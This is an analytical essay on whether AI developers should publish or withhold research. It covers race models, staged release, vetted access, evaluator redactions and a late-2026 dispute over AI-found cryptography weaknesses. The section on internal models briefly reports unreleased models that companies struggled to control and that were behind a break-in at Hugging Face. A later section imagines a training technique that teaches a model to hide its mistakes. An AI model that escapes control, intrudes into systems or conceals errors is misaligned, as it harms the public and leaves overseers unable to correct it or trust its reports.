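Cascio would have disputed the assumption behind the discussion so far, that a large lead is good because it gives the leader time to be careful. A developer nine months ahead in the world's most powerful technology is very close to the unaccountable corporation he feared.

OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2015, before the company retreated from openness. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have powers that others lacked. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that the fear that one company might create human-level AI and determine its values was justified, but she thought complete openness looked as bad as complete secrecy.

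This fear applies even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants, because the owner could use it to dominate everyone else. Armstrong and his colleagues' model leaves this out, since it counts any AI that works safely as a success and attributes any remaining objection to the outcome to the teams' hostility. If the likely winner would rule the others, a hostility close to 1 is a reasonable judgement about the winner, and asking the other teams to feel more friendly would be strange. They might sensibly accept a more dangerous race to avoid being ruled by the owner of a safe AI.

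Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He was less sure who would gain instead. If everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and it belongs mostly to governments, large companies and rich countries. Influence over the future would then roughly follow existing wealth and power. Some would prefer that to rule by whichever laboratory happened to have the best idea, though it differs from what Musk's phrase suggests.

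Openness could also help a small group win the race. When developers keep their research secret, each has to make every discovery itself, which strongly favours large teams. If they share it, a small team can add the last missing idea to everyone else's work, and might take control quickly if enough computing power is already available. So openness reduces the danger of a few people taking control when hardware is the bottleneck, but may increase it when the bottleneck is ideas.

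Musk's argument also assumes that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this. Having many AIs does not mean that any of them will act in people's interests, and he observed that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. Openness would probably produce more AIs, but they would be more alike. Developers who share code may build the same flaw into their AIs, which could then all fail together.

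His most important distinction is between capture by a small group and a "singleton", his term for a world with one top-level decision-making body that can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or an effective enough set of treaties. A person can therefore oppose capture and still want a singleton, but openness makes both less likely.

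Bostrom thought losing the chance of a singleton might be catastrophic. If almost anyone could make an organism that devastates the environment, as Joy feared, and protection remained too expensive, somebody in a world of many independent powers would eventually release it, by accident, in a war or as blackmail. Joy concluded that people should give up certain knowledge, whereas Bostrom drew a conclusion about how the world should be organised. He also worried that competing owners would copy digital workers until each earned only enough to pay for its own electricity and hardware, regardless of the workers' welfare, if they have any. A country that passed laws to protect them would lose the business to one that did not.

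On balance, Bostrom judged that the political effects of a tighter race would increase the risk of a permanent catastrophe. Having only a few advanced developers makes agreement easier, but it also makes it easier for one of them to seize control, so nobody can simply choose a just world order over chaos. Someone who trusts the leading companies and governments to negotiate will tend to side with Bostrom. Cascio did not trust them, and the race model does not show that he should have.

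### What is a published method worth?

How much publication tightens a race depends on how much of a developer's lead comes from ideas. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that progress in algorithms had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. According to 机器之心, he added that a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer.

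If he is right, a good method is worth a lot to a rival. Suppose algorithms improve so fast that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a quarter each year. A published method that halves the computing power is then worth six months of progress, because two halvings make a year's improvement. If a rival has nothing similar and can use the method at once, a single paper could cut a nine-month lead to three months.

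The rate of progress is very uncertain, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a several-fold improvement each year plausible but found estimates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The same method would be worth about seven years of progress at the low end and about six weeks at the high end. Faster progress makes any single method less valuable, because rivals will soon find something as good. Kaplan's point therefore implies only that publishing regularly would give away a large part of a leader's advantage, not that every paper is highly valuable.

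The word "algorithm" also covers several things a developer could publish separately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. By these figures, a company that published its model designs but kept its data would share much the smaller source of progress. The experiment used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's threshold, so the proportions could be quite different for a frontier model.

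Who benefits from a published method also depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method multiplies efficiency by only 1.1 in a small run but by four in a run 100,000 times larger. A university would gain almost nothing from reading about such a method, while a rival company with a huge data centre would gain a great deal. Publishing it would therefore tighten the race, as Bostrom feared, but do little to bring about the wider distribution of power that Musk and Cascio hoped for.

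Low training costs, by contrast, let more developers build powerful models. They also weaken one proposed compromise, in which governments let everyone publish algorithms but monitor the computers big enough to use them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for such plans, because smaller, unmonitored computers may soon be enough. Another user replied that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models but perhaps not the strongest. The comments are informal, but the worry is reasonable. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and producing data as well as for the final training run, so a rival with one modest computer and a published method could copy a leader more easily than overtake it.

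### What happens when the strongest models stay inside?

AI companies now keep some models secret, as well as their methods. Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. According to the report, staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

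Keeping a dangerous model internal protects the public from its misuse and stops rivals from learning from its outputs, but it does not protect anyone from the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

It also comes close to what Cascio feared. A company could use its best model to speed up its own research while everyone else worked with weaker ones, and outsiders might not know how far ahead it was. On Anthropic's index, its strongest internal model scored 6.9 points above its best public one in November, more than twice the gap between the two companies' public models. Comparing only the public models would have badly misjudged the company's position.

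Outsiders can still examine an unreleased model if its owner gives them access, but fear of helping rivals limits what they can report. The nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

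Anthropic's explanation is almost exactly Bostrom's racing argument. It may well be sincere, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is mainly protecting its profits. A drawback of accepting the argument is that when a developer keeps its methods secret to preserve time for safety work, the public has to trust it to use the time that way.

Some information the public needs would be of little use to a rival. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

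Even figures like these could worsen a race if knowing a rival's position makes a developer more reckless, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took that risk in November when he published a measure of how well the company's models, including an unreleased one, had learned to predict text. He proposed that developers adopt common limits on this measure, and that no developer cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, although he thought this measure alone would not reflect the gains from later training.

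The two companies were trying to agree to slow down, which the teams in the model cannot do. To make such an agreement, each side has to show the other roughly how far along it is. This disclosure intensifies a race between hostile teams, but it may be the only way for less hostile ones to end it. Two companies can make such an agreement far more easily than twenty could, and the offer does not restrain a developer that publishes no figures.

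## Can developers publish some things and withhold others?

Nearly every AI developer already publishes some things and withholds others. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their progress in late 2026 but kept the methods behind it private, and companies that release their model weights usually withhold their training data. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide such decisions into what a developer releases, when, and to whom. The main options combine these choices differently.

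| Option | What the developer withholds | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing only safety methods | Methods that make AI more capable | All outsiders | Indefinitely |
| Review before publication | Whatever the reviewers consider too dangerous | All outsiders | Until the reviewers approve it, if ever |
| Staged release | The strongest version or abilities | The public | Usually months |
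| Vetted access | The weights or the riskiest abilities | Anyone without approval | As long as the danger lasts |
| Private warning | The details of a weakness | Everyone except those who can repair it | Until a repair or a deadline |

### How AI researchers came to debate publication norms

Until about 2018, AI researchers who campaigned over publication mostly wanted more openness. But that year, Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the field consider assessing some research for risk before publishing it, as biologists and computer security researchers sometimes do. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, includes both a principle in favour of restricting access when misuse would endanger public health or safety and a principle that AI research "should remain open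 and accessible to all."

They trace the disagreement to different beliefs about the risks, about whether withholding works, and about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Beliefs about timing explain part of the quarrel over GPT-2. Practising withholding on a fairly harmless model could seem worthwhile to someone who expected dangerous ones within a few years, but a pointless delay to someone who expected them in fifty. The hacking abilities of the 2026 models suggest that practising was worthwhile.

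Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and most agreed that institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work and asked conferences to consider those harms in peer review. These requests weren't binding, and commercial competition after ChatGPT's release did far more to limit what researchers published.

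### Safety methods without capability methods

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research over time because of safety and security concerns, but to share more work on safety, policy and standards.

Sharing safety work puts a developer at little disadvantage in a race, unless the work also improves capability. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They meant it as a step towards AI that does what people want, and OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT. A reviewer in 2017 would reasonably have called it safety research, but a company that discovered something similar today could reasonably call it a capability method and withhold it.

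Outsiders also need a model to test a safety method on, and a method that works on a small open model may not work on a large private one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by training it further, and notes that standard tests often miss such damage. If a developer publishes a safeguard but gives no one access to the model, outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's own tests.

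### Review before publication

Google announced in 2019 that it reviewed its research for potential abuse before sharing it. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, its reviewers weighed the possible harm against the benefit, and considered how unusual the work was and whether anything could reduce the danger. Biologists can use risk classifications of microorganisms from specialist organisations, but AI reviewers have no agreed scale, so two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same result.

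Even good reviewers would stop a lot of harmless work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten of every 1,000 papers are dangerous, and that reviewers catch nine of them but wrongly stop 5% of the rest. They would hold back nine dangerous papers and about 50 harmless ones. That may be justified if a single paper could lead to a catastrophe, but the research groups behind the harmless papers would have trouble appealing, because the reviewers might be unable to explain their decisions without describing the danger they suspect.

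Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing some research before it begins, as ethics boards do for experiments on people. This would avoid creating results that somebody could leak. It works best for narrow projects, because researchers improving a general method seldom know everything people will do with it.

### Staged release

Developers can release a weaker version of a model first and learn from how people use it before releasing a stronger one. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, releasing it in four sizes between February and November 2019, and said at the final release that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. One critic, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

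OpenAI still releases some models in stages. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model broadly in September but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Because Astra is a closed model, OpenAI can reverse a stage that goes badly. A developer that releases weights has to test beforehand because it can't recall them.

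Özcan and colleagues propose tying openness to demonstrated safety. Most models would remain freely available, but only vetted researchers would have access to those that exceed agreed risk thresholds. A developer might have to present a "safety case", which links a precise claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

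The proposal depends on developers using the same thresholds. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged in 2025 as potentially raising the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks of general ability. Those benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but if it was equally dangerous, Anthropic's caution protected very few people.

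### Access for vetted researchers

Institutions such as the UK Biobank already give sensitive medical data only to approved researchers, who must keep it secure. Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI developers could let credentialed researchers download a risky model's weights on similar terms.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Such leaks become more likely as a developer approves more users. If 200 people each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, whether deliberately or through carelessness, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. With 20 people, it is just under 10%.

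A sandbox avoids this by letting researchers experiment with a model on computers that the developer controls, without receiving the weights. The developer has to pay for the computers and staff, and researchers can't make every change they might want to test. If the developer runs the sandbox itself, it may also be able to watch their work and cut them off. These limits matter most to researchers looking for evidence the developer would rather not see published.

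### Private warning before public disclosure

Security researchers who privately report a flaw to a software company often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish it. The deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw. Without one, the company could leave its customers exposed for years to avoid embarrassment.

Private warnings work less well when nobody owns the thing that needs repair. Thousands of organisations use the same cryptographic methods, and a researcher cannot warn all of them privately. In November 2026, Anthropic shared its findings on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, with a smaller group before publishing them on the 30th. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that rumours in the days before publication "made it seem like the sky was falling". The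 rumours overstated the danger, because the published attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Knodel still thinks that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

### Can a developer start open and close later?

A developer can share its research while it is harmless, gaining recruits and outside help, then stop sharing before the research becomes dangerous. But as Bostrom pointed out, rivals have little reason to rely on a developer's promise to share if it can withdraw the promise.

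The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can put a number on this. For two fully hostile teams that know neither team's capability, with *μ* at 1, believable promises that halved their hostility would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Now suppose each team thinks there is only a probability *p* that the other will keep its promise. Its expected hostility is then 1 − *p*/2, and the chance of disaster is

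(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

At even odds this comes to 33%, so a half-believed promise removes only a third of the risk. A team could become more believable by binding itself never to close its research, but then it would have to publish even when publishing was dangerous.

OpenAI faced this choice from its first weeks. When its founders announced it in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The following month its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, during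 a legal dispute with Musk, so researchers who joined in 2016 for its openness could not have known about it.

The company then gradually became less open. It offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as an online service. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. After GPT-2, it did not openly release any of its main language models until August 2025. That month, after a delay for further safety tests, it released two smaller open models called gpt-oss, but its strongest models remain closed.

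Sutskever's plan was defensible on Bostrom's reasoning, because what OpenAI published in 2016 probably did little to make the final stage of a race closer. But OpenAI could also revise its promise to share the benefits. In 2019 it capped its investors' profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit that controlled it, and in 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept a large stake, so the public may still benefit, but a rival in 2016 would have been right not to trust that promise fully.

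### Who decides what to withhold?

Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories might use the danger of misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves". They hoped that established procedures and institutions would make decisions about what to publish legitimate. Seven years later, companies still make most of these decisions alone, including some about what their critics may publish.

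In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies were privately asking for much more control. They feared that evaluators working inside one company might carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

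The companies' position seems to have softened. Stan says that both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve new firms' reports until those firms knew its models better. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

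As with METR's redacted report on Anthropic, readers can't tell from a note about large cuts whether the company was protecting the public or itself. One of Reuters' sources said that the information companies guard most closely can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, an evaluator might discover that a secret training technique teaches a model to hide its mistakes. The company would have a fair commercial reason to remove the description of the technique, but any other companies using it would never receive the warning.

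A restriction that costs the company money is easier to attribute to safety than one that saves it embarrassment. A company that fears misuse or competition could usually show the full report, in confidence, to a government institute that sells nothing. If it refused, it would most likely be protecting its reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI also currently choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason not to object too strongly to cuts.

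### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In its advisory, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes, the agency revealed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting cryptography already in use, but it gave no details. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a private briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption.

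*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had made unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies and the government had been discussing this since the summer, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

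Several news organisations reported the request, all relying on unnamed sources. A Reuters story carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November, while VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had. The *Financial Times* reported that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency. On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026). The NSA very probably made the request, though its exact terms are uncertain.

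Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. Researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, perhaps because the dates would help a rival estimate how powerful a model the work requires. The companies did not mention a pause.

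This private warning concerns a problem that is unusually difficult to fix. The two companies expect to finish replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. The replacement also can't protect old messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so publishing the method could expose years of private communications even after everyone has installed the new standards. The case for withholding the method is therefore stronger than for an ordinary software flaw.

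The case for stopping the research is weaker. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports private disclosure when organisations need time to protect themselves, but she distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on the company's interests. Castro similarly warns that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed (*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, 2026).

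Her argument is especially strong for the replacement standards. Researchers should attack these as hard as they can before the whole internet adopts them, as they did with HAWK. A pause that covered all AI-assisted cryptography would stop this work when it is most needed.

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, a concern that Goldwasser's argument does not fully answer. A rival that may take years to discover an attack independently can steal a finished one in a day, and pausing the research before anyone finds the attack prevents that theft. The strength of this case for a pause depends on how close the rival already is. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause would soon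 leave American defenders with little or no lead. But Chinese open models seemed to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, and the same may be true of code-breaking.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging what should be published. It protects American communications and breaks into other people's, so it could have a use for a weakness that nobody else knows about. Its safety reasons can be hard to separate from its interest in spying, just as a company's can be hard to separate from its commercial interests. Reuters' sources said the agency was considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings, along with security clearances for people doing sensitive work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Cascio had named the NSA in his essay as one of the secretive bodies that would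 end up controlling restricted technology.

Academic researchers soon felt the effects. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs 2026) describes new safeguards that Anthropic announced around December 8. They stop Claude from helping to find new attacks on widely used cryptography or its post-quantum replacements, even for customers whom Anthropic has already vetted for security work. Anthropic conceded that the safeguards might block legitimate research, including some number theory, but expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That could still include a large share of cryptography research, because most people never ask an AI model about it. If such research made up 0.01% of sessions, the safeguards could affect more than half of it.

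### What can a government restrict?

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption programs as munitions, and people needed an export licence to put one on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment as a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it takes place. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government may regulate code based on what it does.

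A judge can still stop a publication in an extreme case. In 1979 the US government won a temporary order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the order delayed the article by only a few months.

A mathematical paper about a weakness in encryption would have strong protection under these precedents. Model weights are a harder case. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but people don't read the billions of numbers in a model for that purpose. A court might decide that weights are more like a machine than a book and allow the government more control over them.

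The First Amendment limits what the government may forbid, but a company can keep its own research secret. If the NSA merely asked for a pause and the companies agreed, a court has no order to strike down. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private parties to suppress speech but may not coerce them. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to tell persuasion from coercion.

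Security clearances would go further. People who receive access to classified information usually agree to submit related writing for official review, and the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former intelligence officer in 1980. A researcher who accepted a clearance would give up some of the freedom that Bernstein sued for. Foreign researchers, who work at all the leading American AI companies, might lose access to their own results. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

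Export controls work better for closed models than for publications. The US government can order a company not to serve foreign customers, as it did with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June, but US export rules generally exempt information that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration withdrew the controls that May.

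Congress could try to ban the release of dangerous weights. If the ban survived in court, the government could enforce it against American developers, the websites that host models and the cloud companies that run them, but it could do little about copies on private computers. Özcan and colleagues mention that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it, and a criminal would be no more likely to obey a ban. The law also couldn't stop foreign developers from publishing. The best open model in early December 2026 was Chinese, and an American ban wouldn't have stopped people from downloading it from abroad.
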